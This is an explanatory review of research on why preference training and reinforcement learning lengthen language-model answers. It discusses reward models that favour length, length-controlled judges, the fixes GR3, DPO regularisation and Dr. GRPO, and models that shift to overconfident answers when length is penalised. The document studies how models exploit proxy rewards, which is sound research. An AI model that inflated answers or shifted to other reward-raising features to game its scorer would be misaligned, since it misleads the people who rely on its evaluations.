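To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket, they subtracted the SFT model's average reward from the PPO model's. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by its number of answers. The result is the gain in reward between answers of nearly the same length.

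In an invented example with two length buckets, the SFT model writes 80% short answers with a reward of 0 and 20% long ones with a reward of 1, averaging 0.2. The PPO model writes 20% short answers with a reward of 0.1 and 80% long ones with a reward of 1.1, averaging 0.9. The total gain is 0.7, but the gain within each bucket is only 0.1, so about 14% of the improvement came from something other than length. The rest came from writing more long answers.

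On WebGPT, the gain within length buckets was 0.02 of the total 0.82, or 2%. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack's share was higher partly because its SFT answers were already long, and the token limit left the model little room to gain reward by lengthening them.

The WebGPT figure is less reliable because the SFT and PPO answers overlapped so little in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore trained a second set of models with λ raised to 0.12, which kept answer lengths on WebGPT closer to the SFT model's. In these models, the share of the gain not due to length was 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

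The 98% of the gain that the bucket method attributes to length may include rewards for useful content. An answer that gives a relevant second reason is longer than one that doesn't, so the method counts any reward for that reason as a gain from length. It can show that reward rose with length, but not whether the added text was useful.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything about an answer except its length:

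R(y) = 1 − | length(y)/L − 1 |

L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens gets 0.5.

They used a pool of about a dozen differently prompted OpenAI models as simulated judges to compare the resulting models with the SFT model. They also tried sampling eight answers from the SFT model and keeping the longest. The percentages below show how often the judges preferred each method's answers to the SFT model's.

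| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118 tokens) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167 tokens) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141 tokens) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 test questions per dataset, the margin of error on each percentage is about four points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. By this measure, a reward model trained on up to 100,000 comparisons did no better than a one-line formula.

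The judges favour long answers, but length can't be all they respond to. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), the paper that introduced them, reports that they chose the longer answer 64% of the time. Human labellers did so 62% of the time, so the judges imitate people's leaning towards length fairly well, whether or not it is justified. On WebGPT, however, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%.

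Training for length therefore seems to have changed the content as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty caused this. Repetitive filler is improbable under the SFT model, so a model that must write more while staying close to it has to add something plausible, such as further description. The RLCD results without the penalty fit this explanation, since answers grew to 163 tokens and the judges had almost no preference for them.

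### Tracing the length to the reward model

PPO could lengthen answers because of the algorithm itself or because of the scores it maximises. *AlpacaFarm* has results that separate the two. Its SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters. Sampling several answers from that model and keeping the one that scored highest under a reward model trained on human comparisons raised the average to 479 characters with 4 samples, 565 with 16 and 680 with 128. This method uses no reinforcement learning and doesn't change the language model's weights, so selection by reward score alone more than doubled the length.

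In the same paper, answers from the base model, LLaMA 7B, averaged 951 characters. SFT reduced this to 278, and PPO on human comparisons raised it to 683 after 40 steps. By 200 steps it had fallen to 496, so further training against a reward model does not always make answers longer.

Singhal and colleagues also tried to keep answers from growing longer by changing PPO. They raised the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length, and dropped long answers from training. Some of these runs failed to raise the reward. In all the others, answers were still longer than the SFT model's, though often much shorter than with ordinary PPO.

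On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and dropping long answers cut it to 127. These shorter answers won 49% and 48% of simulated comparisons against the 230-token ones. The extra 100 or so tokens per answer therefore made almost no difference to the judgments, which is close to the definition of verbosity. But on RLCD, the shorter answers won only 41% to 44% of comparisons against ordinary PPO.

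Since changes to PPO didn't remove the growth, Singhal and colleagues turned to the reward models. They checked how often the preferred answer in each dataset was the longer one. They also sampled eight answers to each request and measured the correlation between length and reward.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
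| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation after balancing the data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy after balancing the data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

Always choosing the longer answer agrees with the labels only slightly more often than chance, yet reward rises strongly with length. The mismatch is greatest on WebGPT, where the labels show the weakest preference for length and the reward model shows the strongest correlation with it. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) independently reports a strong correlation in a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. *One Bias After Another* reports weaker correlations, from 0.27 to 0.47, in newer reward models.

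Balancing means discarding comparisons until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one at each size of length difference. On Stack, this removed the correlation with length, and PPO then shortened answers instead of lengthening them. They averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 after SFT and 257 after ordinary PPO, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. The architecture and the algorithm were the same, so neither makes longer answers inevitable.

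On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance. On RLCD, it hardly changed the correlation, and answers still grew from 59 to 82 tokens.

### Did the reward models exaggerate a weak preference?

Simplicity bias could explain the mismatch if length is so easy to learn that the reward models relied on it far more than the labels justify.

The gap between 55.7% and 0.72 doesn't establish that the reward model learned too strong a preference for length, because the two numbers measure different things. A reward model that has learned only that the longer of two answers wins 55.7% of the time should score the longer answer just 0.23 points higher, since σ(0.23) = 0.557. But length would completely determine its scores, so the correlation could be close to 1. A high correlation may therefore mean that the reward model learned little besides length. PPO will increase length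 even if the preference for it is small, as long as nothing else raises the reward as easily.

We can roughly check whether the reward models exaggerated the gains by using the formula that turns score differences into probabilities. A gain of 0.82 on WebGPT implies that people would prefer a typical PPO answer to an SFT answer about 69% of the time, and the gains on Stack and RLCD imply 71% and 72%. The simulated judges preferred PPO's answers 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. The reward models seem to have overrated the new answers, but we'd expect some overrating from any imperfect score that training maximises, whatever its flaws are.

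Singhal and colleagues found more specific support by training reward models for five passes through the data. For each comparison, they recorded the model's confidence, measured as the score of the answer people preferred minus the score of the other. Most values stayed close to zero, so the models learned almost nothing from most comparisons. When a model strongly favored one answer, it was usually the longer one, whether or not people had preferred it. They conclude that a small set of easy examples in which people preferred the longer answer may dominate the training.

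This pattern partly restates the correlation, because any model whose scores depend mainly on length will be most confident when lengths differ most, and will be wrong when the shorter answer was preferred. A simplicity bias should also lead models to learn length before other features, but the analysis left out the first pass through the data to reduce noise, so it can't show the order of learning. When Singhal and colleagues trained new reward models on just the low-confidence examples, the correlation on WebGPT fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, so a few easy examples can't have been its only cause.

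Better evidence comes from a change to the data that had nothing to do with length. The researchers added comparisons in which an answer to the right question beat an answer to a different question. The correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy on any of them. Reward models that relied much less on length could therefore predict preferences equally well, but ordinary training hadn't produced them. We'd expect this if length was the easiest way to reach the same accuracy, although the added comparisons also supplied new information about relevance. The lower correlation did not always lead to shorter answers after PPO. The average length fell to 139 tokens on WebGPT but rose from 94 to 112 on RLCD.

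The results on the three datasets also fit the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, which predicts that models rely less on crude shortcuts as training data grows. The correlation was highest on WebGPT, the smallest dataset, and lowest on Stack, the largest. This could easily be a coincidence, since there are only three datasets and they differ in almost every other way.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested exaggeration more directly. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to increase one feature at a time, such as wordiness, jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then showed the pairs to people and to four reward models, all trained on the same preference data. Averaged over five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model,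 so reward models can favour features that people don't. The models scored the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the version with more lists and similar formatting.

### How easy would length have to be?

Experiments on artificial data show that networks can prefer an easy feature to a more accurate one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes networks trained on data with two features. One matched the correct label 90% of the time. The other matched it less often but was easier to extract, for example because its values were up to 64 times larger. Some reliance on the less accurate feature can be justified, so the study compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. Linear models stayed close to that classifier. Networks with even one nonlinear layer relied too much on the easy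 feature, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

In their main test of depth, however, the easy feature was right 85% of the time. Length is right 56% to 63% of the time, which is a much weaker signal. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model that has one real feature and one shortcut, and derives a condition for the shortcut to dominate:

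s · (2a − 1) > c

In this formula, a is the fraction of examples in which the shortcut matches the label, and s and c are the strengths of the shortcut and the real feature. Length would have to be 3.8 times as strong as quality for RLCD, where a is 63.1%, and 8.8 times as strong for WebGPT, where a is 55.7%.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel reached a similar conclusion with small networks in *Complexity Matters* (2024). A simple shortcut had little effect on how fast a network learned the real feature until their agreement passed a threshold, beyond which learning slowed sharply. Even at 99% agreement, a network with unlimited data eventually learned the real feature perfectly.

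These results make it harder to believe that simplicity bias alone could make a 56% signal dominant. But in both studies the real feature predicts the label perfectly, and nothing in WebGPT's data seems to do that, since the reward model reached only 61.5% accuracy. If quality is hard to extract from the text, length could well be nine times easier, though nobody has measured this for a reward model.

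The labels also determine whether an easily computed feature raises or lowers an answer's score. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness comparisons, where a short refusal is often the safe choice. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the answers. Length was just as easy to compute on this dataset, so simplicity bias can at most explain why a reward model relies so heavily on length. The preference for longer answers over shorter ones has to come from the data.

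### Information, noise and people's own bias

Some of that preference may be deliberate. *WebGPT*'s labellers received a list of criteria in order of priority. The third was whether an answer contained "additional helpful information", even if that information did not address the question directly, and the last was the amount of irrelevant information. A reward model that learned these instructions accurately would favour fuller answers even without a simplicity bias. Evidence in *Reward Bias Substitution* also suggests that length carries real information about what people want.

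This could also explain why balancing failed on RLCD. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes reliance on an irrelevant feature to labels that favour the feature on average and to the feature's correlation with those that matter. Balancing addresses only the first cause. If a model's more detailed answers tend to be longer, a reward model that has learned to score detail highly will still give longer answers higher scores.

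People may also overvalue length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to different standards of quality. The better documents were nearly always longer, and the lawyers preferred them in 70.3% of 300 comparisons. The researchers then had the model regenerate the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones. When the same lawyers judged the new pairs, they preferred the better document only 43.7% of the time. By a simple calculation, about two-thirds of the better documents' original advantage was associated with length. The researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected bias, because the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis. Either way, an accurate model of these lawyers' preferences would reward length quite strongly.

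Noise in the labels doesn't hide a strong preference for length or explain the reward model's low accuracy. *WebGPT*'s labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, about 16% are wrong, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. The longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons, and without these errors it would have won only about 58%. Even with the errors, a perfect reward model would match about 84% of the labels.

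Noise could make a model more likely to learn a shortcut, though. With 16% of labels wrong, each comparison provides a little less than half as much evidence about a weak cue, so under the compression theory a fuller account of quality would need roughly twice as many comparisons to become worthwhile. *AlpacaFarm* reports a related effect when 25% or more of the training labels were flipped. Picking the highest-scoring answer from ever more samples eventually gave worse answers, which did not happen with fewer flipped labels. The paper didn't test whether reward models trained on noisier labels relied more on length.

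Noise and simplicity bias are therefore compatible explanations. A reward model could favour length because fuller answers are often better, and then rely on it too heavily because the other signs of quality are complex and the labels are noisy. Bias in the simulated judges could explain why the length formula scored so well, but the bucket analysis and the correlations don't involve those judges.

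### One architecture throughout

All the reward models in *A Long Way to Go* were Llama transformers. Singhal and colleagues tried a larger one, Llama 2 13B, and found it only slightly more accurate, but they don't report how closely its scores tracked response length. Without a comparison between architectures like the one Hermann and colleagues made on artificial data, we can't say whether a network with a weaker simplicity bias would have relied less on length.

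In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that others could adapt. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma base models on the same comparisons with the same settings, but the two families still scored answers differently. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about achievement and freedom than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models tended to favour words about love and friendship more. They traced the difference to the pretrained models.

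Repeating the experiment with length instead of values would show whether the base model affects a reward model's preference for long answers. It wouldn't isolate the effect of architecture, because Llama and Gemma were also trained on different text. The experiment would also need to use the same optimiser throughout. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a small network relied heavily on a simple shortcut when trained with plain gradient descent, but made more use of the real feature when trained with Adam.

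## Changing what preference training rewards

Singhal and colleagues traced the extra length to reward models. We can test that explanation by comparing two training runs that differ only in the reward. If only one of them produces longer answers, the difference must come from the reward. Removing a reward model's preference for length is a better test than adding a length penalty, because a penalty will shorten answers whatever made them long.

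### Scaling down the reward for longer answers

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, describe a method called GR3. It modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each request. GRPO compares each answer's reward R with the others in its group:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

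Training then makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. In the chat experiments, each group had eight answers. The researchers scored each answer with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, then subtracted the score of a reference answer and applied σ, so R was always between 0 and 1.

GR3 replaces R with

R / (1 + α·ℓ/m)

where ℓ is the answer's length, m is the average length in the group and α sets the strength of the correction. Simpler methods subtract a penalty for length, so a model can raise its reward by shortening a bad answer just as much as by shortening a good one. In Li and colleagues' tests, such penalties led to rapid shortening and worse performance. Under GR3, an answer with a reward near zero gains almost nothing from being shorter. Using the group's average also avoids a fixed limit that would be too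 tight for requests that need long answers.

They trained two Qwen3 models with and without the correction and tested them on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, two benchmarks in which another model judges the answers. Only the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length.

| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B at the start | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
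| Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B after GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B at the start | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B after GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, while GR3 left it almost unchanged. GR3 still raised the score from 77.2 to 92.8, so the improvement didn't depend on the extra length. Ordinary GRPO achieved most of the same gain. Both runs used the same architecture, starting model, requests, reward model and GRPO loss formula, so none of these made the doubling inevitable. However, Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so GR3 prevented new growth but may have left older padding in place.

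The correction was very weak. In the chat experiments α was 0.00133, so an answer twice the average length lost only about 0.13% of its reward compared with an average one. The use of σ may explain why this was enough. When an answer scores one point above the reference, another point raises R by 0.15, over a hundred times as much as doubling the answer's length lowers it. When it scores seven points above, another point raises R by only 0.0006, which is less than doubling the length lowers it. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so tiny differences can still affect training when all the answers score well. This would fit the training runs by Li and colleagues, in which answers first grew and then shrank under GR3 but kept growing under ordinary GRPO.

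GR3 also matched ordinary GRPO's reward, so much of the extra length that GRPO added raised the reward very little. If the reward model had strongly favored longer responses, that effect would have been hard to cancel with such a small correction.

### Which way newer reward models lean

*One Bias After Another* tests five reward models, including the one Li and colleagues used. For a set of school maths problems, the researchers had a Llama model write a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. They checked how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. Padding the correct answer shouldn't affect this if the scores measure correctness.

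| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer padded | Padded, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

Only the oldest model favours longer answers. It does no better than chance when the answers are of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects length rather than mathematics. All four newer models favour shorter answers, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected, at least for maths.

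The repair works on the reward model's internal activity, without retraining. The researchers averaged the final-layer activity for padded correct answers and for concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference gives a direction p. They then replaced the activity h for any new answer with

h − (p·h)p

which removes whatever part of h lies along p, and computed the score from the result. This removed DeBERTa's preference for padding and most of the gap in three of the newer models. The change in Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

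A single direction captures much of the length feature, which supports the claim that length is an easy feature. In the newer models, though, that direction lowered the scores of padded answers. Removing a direction in the same way failed for sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user, because it also removed useful information.

### What a correlation with length can hide

These maths results seem to conflict with two others. The newer models' scores still rise with length on RewardBench 2, and GRPO training with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, removing the length direction even raised the correlation on RewardBench 2, from 0.37 to 0.44.

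Part of the explanation is that the correlation between length and reward can be different across many requests than among answers to the same request. If essay requests get both longer answers and higher scores than factual questions, reward will rise with length overall, even if length has no effect on which of two essays scores higher. GRPO only compares answers to the same request. *Reward Bias Substitution* measures both correlations, using 64 answers to each AlpacaEval request. Across the five reward models, the average magnitude of the correlation was 0.32 with all requests pooled, but only 0.10 within requests. Within requests, the correlation was 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B and slightly negative for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

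Correcting for the correlation between reward and length across all requests can make reward scores less useful. One published method fits a curve to reward and length across all requests and subtracts it from the scores. This cut the overall correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average magnitude of the correlation among answers to the same request rose to 0.12. Using the corrected AllenAI-Llama-8B scores to pick the best of 64 answers to each maths problem reduced accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

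Even two answers to the same request differ in more than length, since the longer one may also be more complete. Reber and colleagues (2024) address this in *RATE*, by having a language model rewrite an answer to change one feature. Rewriting can have side effects, such as correcting typos, so they rewrite twice. For an answer that starts out long, the estimated effect of length is the average of

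R(shortened, then lengthened again) − R(shortened)

Suppose a long forum answer with typos scores 2 and a shortened version without the typos scores 3, so brevity appears to add a point. Lengthening the short version again raises the score to 3.5. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing them shows that length adds half a point.

In the maths test in *One Bias After Another*, the padded answers are rewrites but the concise answers are originals, so part of the gap in scores may come from the rewriting. The same Llama model wrote both, which should limit the problem. The instruction to make an answer two or three times longer could also have made it worse to read. That would justify a lower score, but not one below the score of a wrong answer.

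A reward model can penalise padding in maths and still reward longer answers elsewhere because they contain more content. As with PPO, even a weak preference for length can make answers much longer.

### When the pressure moves to another feature

Shorter answers don't prove that a repair worked, because the model may have learned another way to raise its reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* tests this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained by GRPO with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The researchers trained four models at each of three length penalties: 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. They measured accuracy on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, the confidence the models stated in those answers, and accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

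| Penalty per 100 tokens | Tokens | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 81% | 56% | 60% |
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

With the largest penalty, answers were 17% shorter than without one. The models were also wrong much more often on TriviaQA, yet slightly more confident. Training without a penalty caused neither problem.

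The paper's explanation is that cautious phrases add to the length penalty and also lower the reward model's score. In *One Bias After Another*, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made the reward models an average of 23 percentage points less likely to choose it over an incorrect one.

A simplified calculation in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows how this can happen without any change in how the reward treats confidence. Suppose the reward is a sum of normally distributed features, with equal weight on each. If we remove the weight on length, the average of another feature, such as confidence, changes by

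−c/β

where c is the covariance of length and confidence in the starting model's answers, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If shorter answers tend to be more confident, c is negative and confidence rises. Since c depends on the model being trained, tests of the reward model on a fixed set of answers can't predict the change. The paper proves a general version: identical results on such a test are compatible with a successful repair, a shift to another feature, or plain damage. Testing the trained model on several features can tell these apart.

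The experiment is less conclusive than the theory. Stated confidence rose by only four points, too little to explain the 15-point fall in accuracy. The researchers did not check whether the reward had come to depend more on confidence, or whether the models refused more questions. A large penalty may simply have damaged the models' answers to open questions, although MMLU accuracy held up. GR3's much gentler correction may avoid the problem, but Li and colleagues tested their chat models only on Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval, so a similar loss of factual accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

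The run without a penalty used the same reward model as Li and colleagues, but answers grew by only 6%. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, whereas Li and colleagues allowed 4,096. The starting models and settings also differed, so the limit may not be the whole reason. How much a reward model lengthens answers therefore depends on how developers use it.

### DPO lengthens answers without a reward model

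DPO has no separate reward model to fix, but Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that it still lengthens answers. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the first dataset and 8% longer in the second. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

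DPO does have an implicit reward, which is

r = β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π is the model being trained and π_ref is the model it started from. On the answers in the dataset, this reward had little or no correlation with length. On the trained model's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of its variance. Park and colleagues conclude that the bias appears when the model moves beyond the answers it trained on.

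However, some of that correlation would appear even if the model had never learned to favor length. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, and when the trained model writes the answer, each token's expected contribution is zero or more, so longer answers tend to accumulate a higher implicit reward. The doubling in answer length is better evidence than the correlation that the model learned to favor length.

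Their repair adds a term to the DPO loss, which becomes

−log σ( r_w − r_l + α(ℓ_w − ℓ_l) )

where w marks the preferred answer, l the rejected one, and ℓ their lengths. The added term accounts for part of the preference in advance, so the model learns less from comparisons that length could explain. With α at 0.01, a comparison whose preferred answer is 50 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.38 instead of the usual 0.5. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. Models trained this way wrote answers much closer in length to those of the SFT model.

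On the conversations, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. With the added term, length hardly changed at first and the win rate rose steadily. The final win rate was higher than ordinary DPO's, and the answers were almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO picks up length quickly and then fails to learn subtler features. Simplicity bias would predict this if length is the easiest feature to learn. The analysis by Singhal and colleagues couldn't test that prediction. But the comparison covers one small model and one dataset, and GPT-4's bias toward longer answers may have contributed to the early peak.

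### How few examples it takes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how quickly a reward model picks up an easy feature, either lists or bold text. They removed every comparison containing the feature from a set of up to 71,600, then added a few in which the preferred answer had the feature and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in the feature.

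| Biased comparisons added | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 comparisons, or 0.14% of the data, were enough to create a clear preference for lists. With only 200 test pairs, each percentage could be off by as much as seven points, but the main increases are far larger. The language model already used bold text and lists often, and it used them even more after DPO on training pairs chosen by biased reward models.

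The compression theory of Marty and colleagues helps explain why so few examples suffice. If nothing else distinguishes two answers, a rule that predicts the preferred one saves about one bit per comparison, so a rule that takes 100 bits to describe yields a net saving after roughly 100 comparisons. But the experiment made learning unusually easy. In the added comparisons, the feature always predicted the preferred answer and had no competing feature, and nothing in the rest of the data contradicted it. Length is present in every comparison and often predicts the wrong answer. The result shows that a reward model can learn a format from few examples, but not that it would choose the format over a better sign of quality. Zhang and colleagues also did not test length bias in this experiment.

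### Judges that favour length

Developers rely on judges to choose between models, so a judge's preference for length can influence training even when the reward model doesn't share it. Zhang and colleagues found that in data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. In AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. The answers came from different models and requests, so the larger gap doesn't prove that GPT-4 is more biased than people. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in their answers.

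Dubois and colleagues (2024) introduced a correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a formula to the judge's choices, roughly

P(model wins) = σ(a + b·g(d) + q)

where a is the model's general advantage over the model it is compared with, d is the difference in length, g is a function that levels off for large differences, b is the weight the judge gives to length, and q adjusts for the difficulty of the request. They then calculate the win rate with d set to zero. If a and q are zero and the length term is 0.6, for example, the model wins 65% of comparisons before the correction and 50% after it.

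The correction is an estimate, because nobody judges a version of the answer at the other length. Like the length buckets of Singhal and colleagues, it can count credit for useful content as credit for length. RATE addresses this problem in reward models by changing the answers themselves.

Qwen3-4B's results depended heavily on the benchmark. After ordinary GRPO, its answers were twice as long, and its score rose by 19 points on Arena-Hard-Auto, which did not correct for length, but fell by 6 on AlpacaEval, which did. Length may not explain the whole difference, because the two benchmarks also use different requests. Still, a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard-Auto would have seen a large improvement and had little reason to object to the longer answers.

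Judges also supply training data. GPT-4 labelled the comparisons in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. In the version Zhang and colleagues examined, the preferred answers averaged 198 words and the others 175. This gap is smaller than AlpacaEval's, possibly because GPT-4 scored the answers separately for helpfulness, honesty and other qualities. A model trained on those labels can still learn to write longer answers, and a judge with similar preferences may then rate the model as improved because of the added length.

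## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers: how the loss formula affects length

Reward models and judges can give long answers higher scores, but outputs can also get longer when training doesn't score style. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the reward is typically 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, starting from a base model, and its outputs got longer throughout training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two models on 500 maths problems. Correct responses averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, while incorrect ones averaged 1,039 and 8,206.

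In these responses, the model first writes out its reasoning, which many chatbots hide or fold away, and then gives a final answer. The final answer to a maths problem may be a single number, so nearly all of the growth must be in the reasoning, which can grow by thousands of tokens that the user may never see. A final answer is verbose if it is longer than the user needs, and reasoning is verbose if it is longer than the model needs to get the answer right. "Response" here means the reasoning and the final answer together, which is what most studies count.

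### The division by length in GRPO

Many developers use GRPO for this kind of training. With G responses in each group, it adjusts the weights to raise

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ·Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ )

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and Aᵢ is its advantage, which measures how its reward compares with those of the rest of the group, like A in the previous section. The ratio ρᵢₜ compares the current probability of token t with its probability when the model wrote the response. The clip function limits how much the objective can gain from changing any one token's probability. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and each token has a weight of Aᵢ/|oᵢ|, ignoring the factor 1/G.

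Suppose a wrong response has an advantage of −1. Each token gets a penalty of 0.01 if the response is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long.

The penalties add up to 1 in both cases, but this still favours the longer response because of how it affects the decision to stop. Suppose that after 100 tokens the model is equally likely to stop or to write another 900, and that its answer will be wrong either way. If it stops, training makes stopping less likely, with a weight of 0.01. If it continues, training makes continuing less likely, but with a weight of only 0.001. The first effect is larger, so on average the model becomes less likely to stop. With equal weights, the two effects would cancel.

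For correct responses with an advantage of +1, training reinforces stopping with a weight of 0.01 and continuing with a weight of 0.001, so the model becomes more likely to stop. Dividing by length therefore favours short correct responses and long incorrect ones.

Liu and colleagues also examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO. All five divided the loss by response length, although the PPO formula doesn't include this division. The researchers suspect that the practice came from pretraining code, where every sequence fills a window of fixed length and the division is harmless. Some earlier reports of growing responses came from teams whose code divided by response length.

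### Taking the division out

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum length allowed, instead of the response's length. With a constant of 1,000, every token in either wrong response gets a penalty of 0.001. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, since that division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

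The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on competition maths problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. At first, responses grew along with the reward in both runs. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, and Dr. GRPO prevented this. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong responses, with no loss of accuracy. Both runs used the same architecture, base model, questions and reward, so the formula must explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the division by length, because Dr. GRPO changes two things at once.

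Accuracy can improve a lot without that division. In a separate run, Dr. GRPO raised the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 38.2% to 51.4%, with responses limited to 3,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues also trained a small Llama model that had received extra maths pretraining. Under GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning. Response length grew less under Dr. GRPO.

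The effect of GRPO's formula can also be small. *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared early and late stages of GRPO training on school maths problems. Wrong responses grew by only 5%, from 281 to 295 tokens, while right ones stayed at 212. Liu and colleagues would predict this direction of change.

### When the same repair makes responses longer

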